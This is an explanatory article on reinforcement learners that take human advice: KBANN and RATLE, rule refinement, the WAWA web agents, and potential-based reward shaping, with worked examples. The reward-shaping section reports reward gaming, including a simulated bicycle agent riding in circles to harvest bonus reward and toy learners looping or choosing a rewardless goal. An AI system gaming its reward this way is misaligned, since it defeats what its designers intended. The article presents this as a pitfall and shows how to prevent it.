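# Advice-taking reinforcement learners: turning human advice into value and reward terms

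## What it means to advise a reinforcement learner

An advice-taking reinforcement learner is a program that learns a task by trial and error and also accepts general suggestions from a person about how to do it. Researchers built such programs mainly between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, and tested many of them on simulated soccer. For example, a person might advise a simulated player to shoot whenever it is near the goal and the goalkeeper leaves a wide enough gap. The system automatically translates this advice into numbers or formulas that its learning algorithm can use. The player's later experience can strengthen, alter or cancel the advice. In most of these systems, the person had to write the advice in a formal language with a small fixed vocabulary. Researchers wanted the systems to accept advice in English, but only partly achieved this.

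### Learning from reward alone

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers that measure its success. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. A policy assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. The agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward in the long run. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

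A small soccer task called BreakAway illustrates these terms. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues built it on the simulator of the RoboCup robot soccer competition and described it in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression* (2005). Two attackers have ten seconds to score against a goalkeeper. The state consists of 13 numbers, mostly distances and angles between the players and the goal. The attacker with the ball can shoot, pass or move in one of four directions. The reward is +2 for a goal, 0 for a missed shot, and −1 if the ball goes out, the goalkeeper takes it or time runs out.

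Many reinforcement learners use Q-values to choose actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Once the estimates are good, the learner can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value. It must also try other actions now and then, or it would never correct an estimate that is too low. The BreakAway attackers, for example, acted at random 2.5% of the time.

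Q-learning, one of the standard methods, corrects an estimate after every step. Suppose action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give the rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that takes the observed reward into account. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close. Sarsa, a close relative, replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action that the learner really takes next.

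Suppose an attacker passes the ball in a state where the Q-value of passing is 0.5, and the pass brings no reward. In the new state, the best action is shooting, with a Q-value of 1.2, but the attacker explores by moving left, which has a Q-value of 0.4. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, Q-learning compares the old estimate with 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and raises the value of passing to 0.558. Sarsa compares it with 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and lowers the value to 0.486.

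A table of Q-values works only when there are few states. BreakAway's distances and angles vary continuously, so it needs a function approximator, a formula with adjustable weights that computes Q-values from features of the state. Maclin and colleagues used a weighted sum for each action, after dividing every feature several times into overlapping bins. Other researchers used neural networks. With either method, a correction in one state also shifts the estimates for similar states. The learner can therefore estimate values for states it has never visited, though these estimates may be wrong.

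Learning in this way took a long time. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, attributed much of the delay to the learner's need to reach the goal by chance before it can learn to reach it deliberately. If chance successes are very rare, this takes very long. In BreakAway, two attackers who choose actions at random score in less than 3% of games. Even after a goal, credit reaches earlier actions slowly. The goal raises the value of the final shot, but under the simple one-step rule, the value of the pass before it rises only when the attackers come through a similar position again. Lin doubted that these methods, with a function approximator, could carry credit accurately through more than about 20 actions.

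A learner can also get stuck in a bad habit. Lin describes a robot that had to dock with a battery charger by driving into it. The robot quickly learned to avoid obstacles, so it kept away from the charger and never learned to dock. Larger tasks make these problems worse. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, note that early researchers thought reinforcement learning would need information from outside the environment to cope with real-world problems.

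### From the advice taker to five steps

The idea of telling a program how to do better is older than either algorithm. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed an "advice taker", a program that would reason in a formal language, most likely a part of predicate logic. A person could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it" and would need little or no knowledge of how it worked. McCarthy thought that a program able to learn something must first be able to accept it from someone else, and he planned to leave learning from experience until later. He argued that a machine searching through arbitrary behaviours will hardly ever find an interesting one, whereas a sentence can briefly express an abstract principle, such as a strategic idea in checkers that no learning program of the time could have discovered.

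Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow turned the proposal into a general framework in 1981. Their card-playing program took concepts, rules and heuristics as LISP expressions. Najar and Chetouani call it the first implemented advice-taking system. Later writers condensed the framework into five steps: request, interpret, operationalize, integrate and evaluate.

For example, a system that takes soccer advice first asks for the advice or just receives it. According to *Automated Advice Taking*, a set of course notes from Cardiff University, a system may also look for gaps in its own knowledge and ask for a remedy. It then interprets a remark such as "shoot when you're close and have an opening" as an internal expression about distances and angles. Next, it operationalizes that expression, which means putting it into a form that changes what the player does. It integrates the result with its existing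 knowledge, which may contradict it, and finally evaluates whether the advice was any good.

Operationalizing advice was hard for the early card-playing programs. For example, advice to avoid taking points in hearts doesn't specify which card to play. *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (Mostow, 1983) describes a system that rewrote such advice through a series of program transformations. Different series could turn the same advice into very different procedures, and a user had to help choose among them. Reinforcement learners made advice easier to operationalize and evaluate. Their advisers usually named the action outright, so operationalizing, or compiling, the advice meant translating it into weights, bonuses, reward terms or constraints. The reward provided a ready-made way to evaluate the advice.

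By the middle of the 1990s this had become a small research field. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, reported that good advice increased a learner's reward no matter when in training it was given. A 1995 workshop at the International Machine Learning Conference, *Agents that Learn from Other Agents*, had eleven research reports and devoted much of its programme to learning from instruction. The National Science Foundation supported the Wisconsin group's work on advice with $276,300 between 1996 and 2002.

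### What counts as advice

Advice, in the sense that fits these systems best, is a general and possibly wrong statement by a person about what to do in some class of situations, which the learner may follow, refine or discard. Maclin and colleagues give an example for BreakAway. In slightly simplified notation it runs:

IF distance_to_goal ≤ 15 AND angle_past_goalkeeper ≥ 25 THEN PREFER shoot TO pass

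The distance is measured in metres, and the angle is measured in degrees between the attacker's line to the centre of the goal and the attacker's line to the goalkeeper. The rule covers every position that meets both conditions, including positions where no attacker has stood yet. It may be bad advice in some of them, for instance when a teammate is waiting in front of an open goal.

The literature uses "advice" more loosely. Najar and Chetouani find the term vague and define it as any teaching signal that a teacher can give without performing the task. Their definition includes remarks about a single moment as well as general rules. Maclin and colleagues' list of advice-taking methods includes several systems that the narrower definition excludes.

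In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992), a teacher suggested single actions while the learner performed the task, like someone shouting "shoot!" to a soccer player. Najar and Chetouani describe the mechanism as positive reinforcement of the suggested action. The advice applies only to the current state, and the function approximator determines which other states are similar enough to call for the same action.

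Lin taught by demonstration. The teacher performed the task, and the system recorded each step as a state, an action, the next state and a reward. It then replayed the recordings through the same update rule that handled the learner's own experience. Lin tested this in a game on a 25-by-25 grid, where an agent collects food and dodges enemies, and played two games as lessons. The lessons made almost no difference in an easier version of the task. In a harder version they sped up learning without a significant gain in final performance. They helped the docking robot far more. It became able to learn its task after one lesson, and learned it rapidly after four. The learner can correct such lessons as readily as advice, because it still works out for itself what the demonstrated actions are worth. But a recording doesn't specify when the same action would be right again.

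Praise and blame differ from advice because they evaluate something the learner has already done. A trainer watches the learner and presses a button to give a score, perhaps +1 or −1. A −1 for passing doesn't indicate whether the attacker should have shot or run with the ball.

A partial program is the hardest case to separate from advice. Andre and Russell (2000), in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the user write a program for the agent that leaves some choices open. The learning algorithm, which they proved to converge, fills in the rest. Like advice, such a program can cover whole classes of situations, but the learner considers only policies that fit the program. Suppose a soccer program makes the player shoot from anywhere within 15 metres and leaves open only which corner to aim for. The player will then never learn to pass from there, even if passing would bring more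 goals. A learner can, at least in principle, overcome wrong advice, but it cannot overcome a mistake in the fixed part of a partial program.

### Where advice enters the learner

Najar and Chetouani sort the methods by the stage of learning they affect. A value-based learner computes values from rewards, derives a policy from the values, and uses the policy to make each decision. Advice can come in at any of these points. For example, an attacker in a certain state might have Q-values of 0.5 for passing and 0.4 for shooting, while the adviser thinks shooting is better.

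If the advice changes the reward, the system might add 0.5 to it whenever the attacker shoots from there. The estimated value of shooting doesn't change until the attacker tries a shot. Suppose each shot would otherwise have been worth 0.4, and α is again 0.1. Over three shots, the estimate rises to 0.45, 0.495 and then 0.536, overtaking passing after the third. The extra reward also raises the value of earlier actions that led to this position, and it can even change which policy is best. Under certain conditions, designers can prevent that change with potential-based shaping, which computes the bonus as a difference between values assigned to successive states.

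Advice that enters through the value function works faster. The system can add 0.2 to the Q-value of shooting, raising it to 0.6, so that the attacker will prefer to shoot at the next opportunity. In learners that store a separate policy, the system can instead directly raise the probability of shooting. The smallest intervention is to bias a single decision. The system makes the attacker shoot this once, or limits its choice to a few actions, and does not change any estimates until the result comes in.

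Most systems that accepted general rules applied them to values. Maclin and Shavlik, for example, compiled advice into the neural network that computed the Q-values, using KBANN, a method that turns rules into network units and weights. Bignold and colleagues divide the learner slightly differently, into reward, internal processing and action selection. Their division groups values and policy together, but the choice between the two divisions makes little difference.

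### The reward sets the goal

In most of these systems, the environment's reward defines success, and advice is a revisable hint about how to achieve it. A BreakAway attacker earns +2 for a goal, however it is scored. If passing from close range turns out to bring more goals than shooting, the attacker should pass, whatever the adviser wrote. Maclin and colleagues penalize departures from the advice without forbidding them, so that contrary data can outweigh the advice. Torrey, Walker and colleagues, from the same research group, also let their learner refine or discard advice after further experience. Refinement here means any change that experience makes to compiled advice, including cancelling it.

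The division between goal and hint is less clean in practice. A learner can discover that its advice is bad only if it sometimes does something else, and strong advice makes that rarer. Rewards also often contain hints. Maclin and colleagues gave missed shots a neutral 0 because they did not want to discourage shooting, which is an opinion about tactics. Lin gave the agent on the grid a reward of 0.4 for each piece of food to make it learn sooner, although in theory the need to stay alive should have been enough to teach it to eat.

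Little of this work involved English. McCarthy planned to use a formal language from the start, and Maclin and Shavlik's advisers wrote in a simple programming language. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004), however, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues wanted to advise soccer players in English. They split the job into two components, one to translate English into a formal advice language and the other to use the formal advice in the learner. For the formal language they chose CLang, the coach language of the RoboCup simulated league.

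A formal language also limits what an adviser can express. Lin remarked that human teachers must teach in terms of what the robot can sense, and in BreakAway that means 13 features. An adviser who notices that the goalkeeper always dives to the left cannot express this. Advisers also needed to know more about the program than McCarthy had hoped. Before Maclin and colleagues introduced PREFER, their format required the adviser to give an action a numerical value, for instance that the Q-value of shooting should be at least 1. They conceded that this is difficult for anyone who does not know how Q-values work. PREFER removed this requirement, but the adviser still had to know the names of the features and choose the values of 15 metres and 25 degrees.

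## Advice compiled into the weights of a neural network

A learner that computes its Q-values with a neural network stores what it has learned in the weights on the links between the network's units. To advise such a learner, a system must turn a rule into weights that produce the advised behaviour immediately and that later training can still change. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin developed a method for this called KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks). Towell's 1991 thesis tested it on problems in molecular biology, where the network only sorted examples into classes. Maclin and Shavlik later adapted the method for reinforcement learning, where the learner has to act.

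### Turning a rule into a unit

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by the weights on their links, adds the results and subtracts a threshold. It then passes the total x through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which gives an output between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive total gives nearly 1 and a large negative total gives nearly 0. Input units hold the features of the situation, output units hold the answers, and hidden units lie between them.

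*A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) explains how KBANN builds a network from rules. The facts that the rules mention become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and final conclusions become output units. Each condition of a rule becomes a link with a high weight. Shavlik's example has three rules: *a* holds if *b* and *c* hold, *b* holds if *d*, *e* and *f* hold, and *c* holds if *f* and *g* hold. The network therefore has an output unit for *a*, hidden units for *b* and *c*, and input units for *d*, *e*, *f* and *g*. It also has an input unit for *h*, a feature that no rule mentions, with zero-weight links to the hidden units in case *h* turns out to matter.

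The threshold makes a unit behave like the word "and". Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik (2002), in *A System for Building Intelligent Agents that Learn to Retrieve and Extract*, give the formula

threshold = weight × (number of conditions that must be true − 0.5)

and use a weight of 5. A rule with two conditions then needs a threshold of 5 × 1.5 = 7.5, and its unit behaves as follows:

| Conditions that hold | Weighted sum | Sum minus threshold | Output |
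|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| One | 5 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0 | −7.5 | below 0.001 |

With weights of 4, the threshold would be 6, and the output would be 0.88 when both conditions hold and 0.12 when only one does. Larger weights bring the unit closer to strict logic but make it harder to retrain, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends. With weights of 10, the output would be 0.993 when both conditions hold, but an error would change the unit's input weights only about a tenth as fast as with weights of 5.

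A condition that must be false gets a negative weight and doesn't raise the threshold. For the rule "near the goal and no defender in the way", the weights are 5 and −5 and the threshold is 2.5. If any one of several conditions is enough, a threshold of 2.5 means one true input switches the unit on.

The network then trains on examples, usually by backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Training can weaken a condition that the rule should not have had, or add one that the rule's author forgot by increasing the strength of a zero-weight link.

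Shavlik reports results from four domains, all with imperfect rules. When training examples were few, KBANN's networks classified new cases significantly better than networks that started from small random weights. In the domains with enough data to test larger training sets, the two kinds of network ended up equally accurate, so additional examples could make up for the lack of rules.

Missing conditions in the rules did more harm than unnecessary ones. Towell added false conditions to a set of rules, and the resulting network still did better than an ordinary one until the rules had grown by 50%. Deleting correct conditions removed the advantage sooner, at 25%. Training can weaken the strong link created by an unnecessary condition, but when a condition is missing, the rules don't indicate which of the many unused inputs matters. If the same holds for advice, it is better for an adviser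 to mention too many conditions than too few.

Training can also erode correct rules, because many training methods steadily shrink all weights towards zero to keep a network simple. Shavlik reports Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that knowledge-based networks should instead shrink their weights towards their starting values, which would preserve the rules unless the data contradict them.

### A small programming language for advice

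KBANN's rules describe a single moment, but advice about a game often describes a sequence, such as stepping around an obstacle. Maclin's 1995 thesis presented two systems that added memory. The first, FSKBANN, accepted rules organised around a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a few states and moves between them. It compiled these rules into a recurrent network, which has a memory because it feeds some of its outputs back in as inputs at the next step. Maclin used FSKBANN to improve a standard algorithm for predicting the local structure of proteins. The second system, RATLE, used a similar kind of memory in a reinforcement learner.

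Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, describe how a person advises this learner. The person watches it play and can interrupt at any time with an instruction in a simple programming language. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of course slides from Kansas State University about the 1994 paper, reproduces two such instructions. In slightly simplified notation, the first is:

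IF enemy IS (near AND west) AND obstacle IS (near AND north)
THEN MULTIACTION MoveEast, MoveNorth END

MULTIACTION introduces a plan of several steps. Here the agent moves away from the enemy and then around the obstacle, which ends up directly to its west and can shield it. The second instruction contains a loop:

WHEN surrounded AND OKtoPushEast AND enemy IS near
REPEAT PushEast, MoveEast
UNTIL NOT OKtoPushEast OR NOT surrounded

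An agent that follows this advice tries to get out of a tight space by pushing the obstacle to its east and stepping into the gap. It repeats both actions until it escapes or can push no further.

The game's designers had to connect words such as "near" to what the agent senses. The agent divides its surroundings into sectors, and each input to the network gives the percentage of one sector that one type of object fills. "Near" is therefore a fuzzy term, true to some degree between 0 and 1. An enemy that half fills a nearby sector is near to a lesser degree than one that fills it. The designers defined such terms for each task, and the adviser then used them without giving any distances.

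### Following one rule through the network

When RATLE receives the instruction about the enemy to the west and the obstacle to the north, the network already has inputs for the sectors, some hidden units with weights from earlier training, and one output for each action, which gives its Q-value. RATLE leaves the existing hidden units alone and adds new ones beside them, so it can accept advice in the middle of training. KBANN would have built a network from the rule before training began.

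The compiler first adds a hidden unit, A, for the rule's conditions. Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik used weights of 5, which give A a threshold of 7.5. If both conditions hold fully, A's output is 0.92. If the enemy is near and west to degree 0.9 and the obstacle is near and north to degree 0.8, the weighted sum is 8.5 and the output is 0.73. If both degrees are 0.6, the sum is 6 and the output is 0.18. A's output thus falls gradually as the situation becomes less like the one the adviser described.

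The compiler then links A to the output for MoveEast. Suppose the Q-values were 0.4 for MoveEast and 0.7 for MoveNorth before the link was added, and the link has a weight of 0.5. When both conditions hold fully, A adds 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46 to the value of MoveEast, raising it to 0.86. The agent now prefers to move east, although it has learned nothing new from experience.

For the second step, the network must store the fact that the plan has begun. According to Nandivada's diagram, the compiler adds a unit called State 1, whose output becomes an input at the next step. The network also receives the agent's previous action as an input. A second hidden unit, B, combines these two inputs, and its output raises the value of MoveNorth. If State 1 repeats A's output of 0.92 and the agent has just moved east, B's weighted sum is 4.6 + 5 = 9.6 and its output is 0.89. If the agent explored by moving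 south instead, the sum is 4.6 and B's output is 0.05. The agent then drops the plan and chooses its next action as usual.

The loop works the same way but needs more units. One hidden unit detects the starting conditions and raises the value of PushEast. Another unit raises the value of MoveEast if the agent has just pushed as part of the loop. A further unit raises the value of PushEast again if the agent has just completed the move, is still surrounded and can still push east.

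When advice refers to a term or action that the network already defines, the compiler keeps the old definition and adds the new one beside it. For example, a second rule about moving east does not replace the first.

### How experience revises the advice

After each action, Q-learning computes a newer estimate of the action's value, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to it. Backpropagation trains the new units in the same way as the old ones. Suppose the agent moves east as advised, but another enemy is waiting there, and the newer estimate for MoveEast is only 0.2. The network's output was 0.86, so the error is −0.66.

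With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on the link from A to MoveEast falls by 0.1 × 0.66 × 0.92 = 0.06, from 0.5 to 0.44. The weights on A's own inputs fall only from 5 to about 4.998, because the error reaches them through a weak link and a flat part of the sigmoid. Training therefore changes how strongly the learner follows a rule much faster than it changes the conditions under which the rule applies. Even if no other weight changed, four such updates would push the value of MoveEast below the 0.7 of MoveNorth. The agent would then stop following the advice, except when it occasionally explores. The link would still have a weight of about 0.28, so part of the advice would remain in the network.

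Experience can also add an exception to the rule. If moving east fails only when a second enemy is near and to the east, the zero-weight link from that input to A gradually becomes negative. The rule then applies less strongly whenever an enemy is on that side. This takes many games, but an adviser who notices the problem can give further advice to counteract the first rule.

### The grid game

Maclin and Shavlik tested the learner in a game on a 7-by-7 grid, which Gustafson (2000) describes in *Paper Review #5*, a student's review of the 1994 paper. The agent collects rewards, avoids obstacles and flees from enemies, which it can also destroy. Each game starts with a randomly generated layout and ends when an enemy catches the agent or after 500 steps. At each step the agent can move or push in one of four directions, or do nothing.

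The agent first trained for 1,000 games without help. It then received one of four sets of advice and trained for another 2,000 games. An agent without advice trained for all 3,000 games as a baseline. The following averages come from Nandivada's slides:

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
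| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four sets of advice increased total reward by 30% to 52%, and the gains were statistically significant at the 99% level. The other columns are stronger evidence that the advice itself was responsible. Advice about eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number of enemies captured, while advice about being surrounded increased survival time the most, by about 40%. The extra hidden units made the network larger, but size alone would not explain why each set of advice had its greatest effect on the behaviour it described.

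The agents were still weak players. Even the longest-surviving agents averaged only 46 of a possible 500 steps, and the agent with the best advice on eliminating enemies captured fewer than one enemy every two games.

Maclin and Shavlik also compared giving the advice at the start, after 1,000 games and after 2,000 games. The agents converged to the same level of reward in each case, so an already trained network could still absorb new advice. Waiting until the learner's mistakes became visible did not reduce its final performance, but agents that received advice later played worse until then.

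Gustafson was not convinced that advice reduces the amount of training a learner needs. The units and links that advice adds also need training, so a larger network might learn more slowly. The advised agents earned more than the baseline after the same total of 3,000 games, which partly addresses this objection. But the baseline might have caught up with more training, as ordinary networks did in some of the KBANN experiments. In that case, the advice saved time without improving the final result.

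The 1994 system accepted only one piece of advice per training run, which Nandivada lists as a weakness. Maclin and Shavlik removed this limitation in 1996 and showed that later advice could bring further gains. They also found that their method worked better than a naive way of using advice. In Maclin's thesis, which tested agents in two simulated worlds with several agents, a RATLE agent with advice outperformed both an agent without advice and one that received instructions but did not refine them, which suggests that training improved on the instructions.

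Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik write that the agent in the 1996 work also quickly learned to ignore bad advice. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a few bad outcomes stop a rule from deciding the agent's actions. In that game, however, a mistake only lost the agent some reward in a short simulation, so it could try the bad advice many times with little harm.

### Refining advice with a genetic algorithm

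Gordon and Subramanian described a system that compiled advice into rules, rather than into a neural network, and improved the rules with a genetic algorithm (*Multistrategy Learning*, special issue of Informatica, 1993). It accepted more abstract advice than RATLE, whose advisers named the action to take. Gordon and Subramanian's system took a goal as advice and worked out which actions would achieve it.

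One of their tasks was to escape from a pursuer that starts out faster than the agent but is less manoeuvrable. The pursuer loses speed permanently whenever it turns. A human expert advised the agent to slow the pursuer down while it is fast and to avoid it once it is slow. Neither "slow down" nor "avoid" is an action the agent can take, so the compiler worked backwards from each goal. It used general rules about movement, for instance that an agent with something on its right will not face it after turning left. From the advice about a slow pursuer, it derived a rule in this form:

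IF the pursuer's speed is low AND the pursuer is on the right THEN turn left

The advice about a fast pursuer led to a more surprising plan, in which the agent moves towards the pursuer and turns hard when it gets close. The pursuer loses speed because it has to turn hard to follow.

These rules contain words such as "low" and "close", which have no numerical meaning yet. The compiler begins by dividing the range of possible values in half. It also adds a rule that recommends a random action in any situation, in case the advice left gaps. The genetic algorithm then breeds a population of variants from this set of rules. It gives the more successful sets more offspring, combines parts of different sets and makes random changes. Between generations, the agent plays the game using the rules and adjusts each rule's strength according to the outcome.

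This approach suited tasks in which the agent learns how well it did only at the end, because a genetic algorithm can compare whole sets of rules by their final results, whereas Q-learning has to carry credit back step by step. The revised advice also still consists of rules, which a person can read more easily than the weights of a network. However, someone has to supply the knowledge that connects goals to actions. The rules about movement could be used for many tasks, but each new task also needed definitions of terms such as "avoid", rules about the effects of actions and, if there were other agents, rules that predict their behaviour. Gordon and Subramanian tested the approach in two simulated domains and on a Nomad 200 robot.

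### Advice for searching the web

Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik took KBANN in a different direction, from games to the web. Their Wisconsin Adaptive Web Assistant, or WAWA, builds agents that search for pages of a certain kind. An agent has two neural networks. One scores pages and learns from a user's ratings. The other, which scores links, is a reinforcement learner whose actions consist of following links. Both accept advice, such as:

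WHEN the title contains "Joe Smith's home page" STRONGLY SUGGEST SHOWING PAGE

The compiler turns the conditions into a hidden unit as before. The adviser chooses one of four strengths, from "weakly" to "definitely", and the compiler converts that choice into the weight on the link from the hidden unit to the page's score. In one example, a moderate suggestion gets a weight of 2.5, where page scores range from −10 to 10.

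Links need a different kind of score, because a dull page may lead to excellent ones. Before following a link, the agent predicts its value from the text around it. After fetching the page and the best page that it links to, the agent computes a new estimate. It adds the first page's score to the second page's score and the predicted value of the next link. It also subtracts a penalty for each fetch, and it discounts later items. Suppose the two pages score 4 and 6, each fetch costs 1, the next link has a predicted value of 3, and the discount factor is 0.95. The new estimate is then

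(4 − 1) + 0.95 × (6 − 1) + 0.95² × 3 ≈ 10.5

If the agent had predicted 7, backpropagation would use the difference of about 3.5 to correct the link-scoring network. The agent creates these training examples as it searches, without help from the user.

Advice also reduces the number of examples WAWA needs. WAWA has a separate feature for each word in each of many positions, roughly a million in total, and a learner that started with no idea which words matter would need impractically many examples. Features for the words the adviser mentions start with high weights, and all others start near zero. Long training can still lead the learner to use the other features.

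To find any person's home page, the agent also needed rules with variables, such as "?FirstName ?LastName's home page". In 1992 Shavlik had listed rules with variables as an unsolved problem for KBANN. WAWA avoids the problem by filling in the names outside the network. An input unit only indicates whether the word at a certain position matches the first name of the person being searched for. This works only for words inside a 15-word window that slides across the page. Advice that uses the name in any other way needs new rules for each person, and the system removes the units for those rules after the search.

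### How much an adviser had to know

According to the National Science Foundation's summary of the Wisconsin project, advisers don't need to understand the learner's internal representations and algorithms. This is true of the weights and the learning algorithm. An adviser who writes "an enemy is near and west" doesn't choose weights or thresholds and doesn't need to know what a Q-value is. In this respect, RATLE was easier to use than the first version of the advice format the group later developed for BreakAway.

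But the vocabulary is as limited here as in BreakAway. An adviser needs to know that the term "surrounded" exists and roughly which situations it covers. If the designer has defined it as having obstacles on all four sides, advice for an agent with three blocked sides and an enemy on the fourth may never take effect. The adviser would see that the advice wasn't working but couldn't easily find out why. Fuzzy terms make exact boundaries less important, but someone still has to choose them.

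Gordon and Subramanian's system needed less precision from the adviser, since the genetic algorithm could adjust the meaning of "high" and "low" through experience, but it needed more background knowledge. WAWA had the largest vocabulary because advisers could refer to any word on a page, but they still had to write in a formal notation and understand where the system looked for words. After training, it was also difficult to see how the advice had changed. Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik acknowledge that WAWA's networks are hard to understand, and built a program that draws the networks and displays information about each unit and link.

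Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik wrote 76 general rules for the home-page finder, many of them slight variants of one another. They adapted the system and wrote the first version of the advice in one day, then spent parts of two or three more days adjusting it using 100 examples. This is little work for a specialised search program, but they had designed the language themselves. By "user" they mean a developer who builds an agent with the system. Someone who just wanted to find Joe Smith's home page would type the name into a form, and a small program would write the advice.

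## Advice as extra reward

A designer can also advise a learner by giving it extra reward whenever it does what the adviser recommends. Researchers call this reward shaping. It works with any reinforcement learner, because all of them accept rewards, whereas RATLE had to add units to a neural network. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) trace the term to experimental psychology and B. F. Skinner, who trained a rat to push a lever by rewarding every movement towards it.

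The learner cannot distinguish the bonus from the task's reward, so it maximises the sum of the two. If collecting the bonus earns more reward than doing the task, it will learn to collect the bonus instead.

### When the bonus pays better than the task

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

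Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions that leads to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. A designer then adds a bonus of 3 for every step forward. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so an agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this forever and eventually collect more than the 100 at the goal.

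Subtracting 3 from the reward for every step back fixes this. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus, and the agent has to reach the goal to get a positive total.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. For a step from s to s′, the learner receives the extra reward

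F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. In Klassen's row, γ is 1 and the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, so each step forward earns 3 and each step back costs 3.

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy because almost all of the extra reward cancels. Consider a game of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The learner discounts the second step by γ and the third by γ², so the extra rewards add up to

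[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. In a game of N steps, the same cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The learner cannot influence Φ(s₀), because its actions don't affect where the game starts. If the term for the final state is zero, shaping changes the total of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the differences between the actions don't change.

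In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the term for the final state to zero as long as the potentials are bounded, but in a task that ends, the designer has to set it to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An agent starts from a potential of 0 and can choose between two goals. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the agent receives 900 for reaching the first goal and 100 + 9 = 109 for reaching the second, so it learns to prefer the goal that gives no reward. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1.

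Counting the potential as zero wherever a game stops, even when time runs out, solves the problem. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the extra reward on the last step, but uneven potentials one step before the end can cause the same distortion. If a BreakAway attacker is two metres from the goal when its ten seconds run out, it must lose all the extra reward it received for getting there. The same position can keep its usual potential in the middle of another game.

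Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of bonus, apart from rescaling the reward, can change the best policy in some task. A designer who knows nothing about how actions change the task's state therefore has no other safe kind of bonus to choose.

### Why a cancelling bonus still helps

The bonus cancels over a whole game, but it arrives early, when the learner has little other information. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) determines the bonus's exact effect by comparing two tabular Q-learners. One starts with all its Q-values at 0 and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but its Q-values start at the potential of each state.

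Suppose both learners move from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 5, with γ = 0.9 and no reward from the task. The shaped learner's estimate is 0 and its extra reward is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so its error is 2.5. The other learner's estimate is 2 and its target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its error is also 2.5. Wiewiora proved that the two learners make the same corrections after any sequence of experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values, as in nearly all common methods.

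Shaping with state potentials is equivalent to giving the learner an initial estimate of each state's value, which experience then revises. Wiewiora concluded that designers of tabular learners should set these initial values directly instead of changing the reward. With continuous states, shaping may still be useful because the potential can be any function of the state, including one that the learner's function approximator cannot represent.

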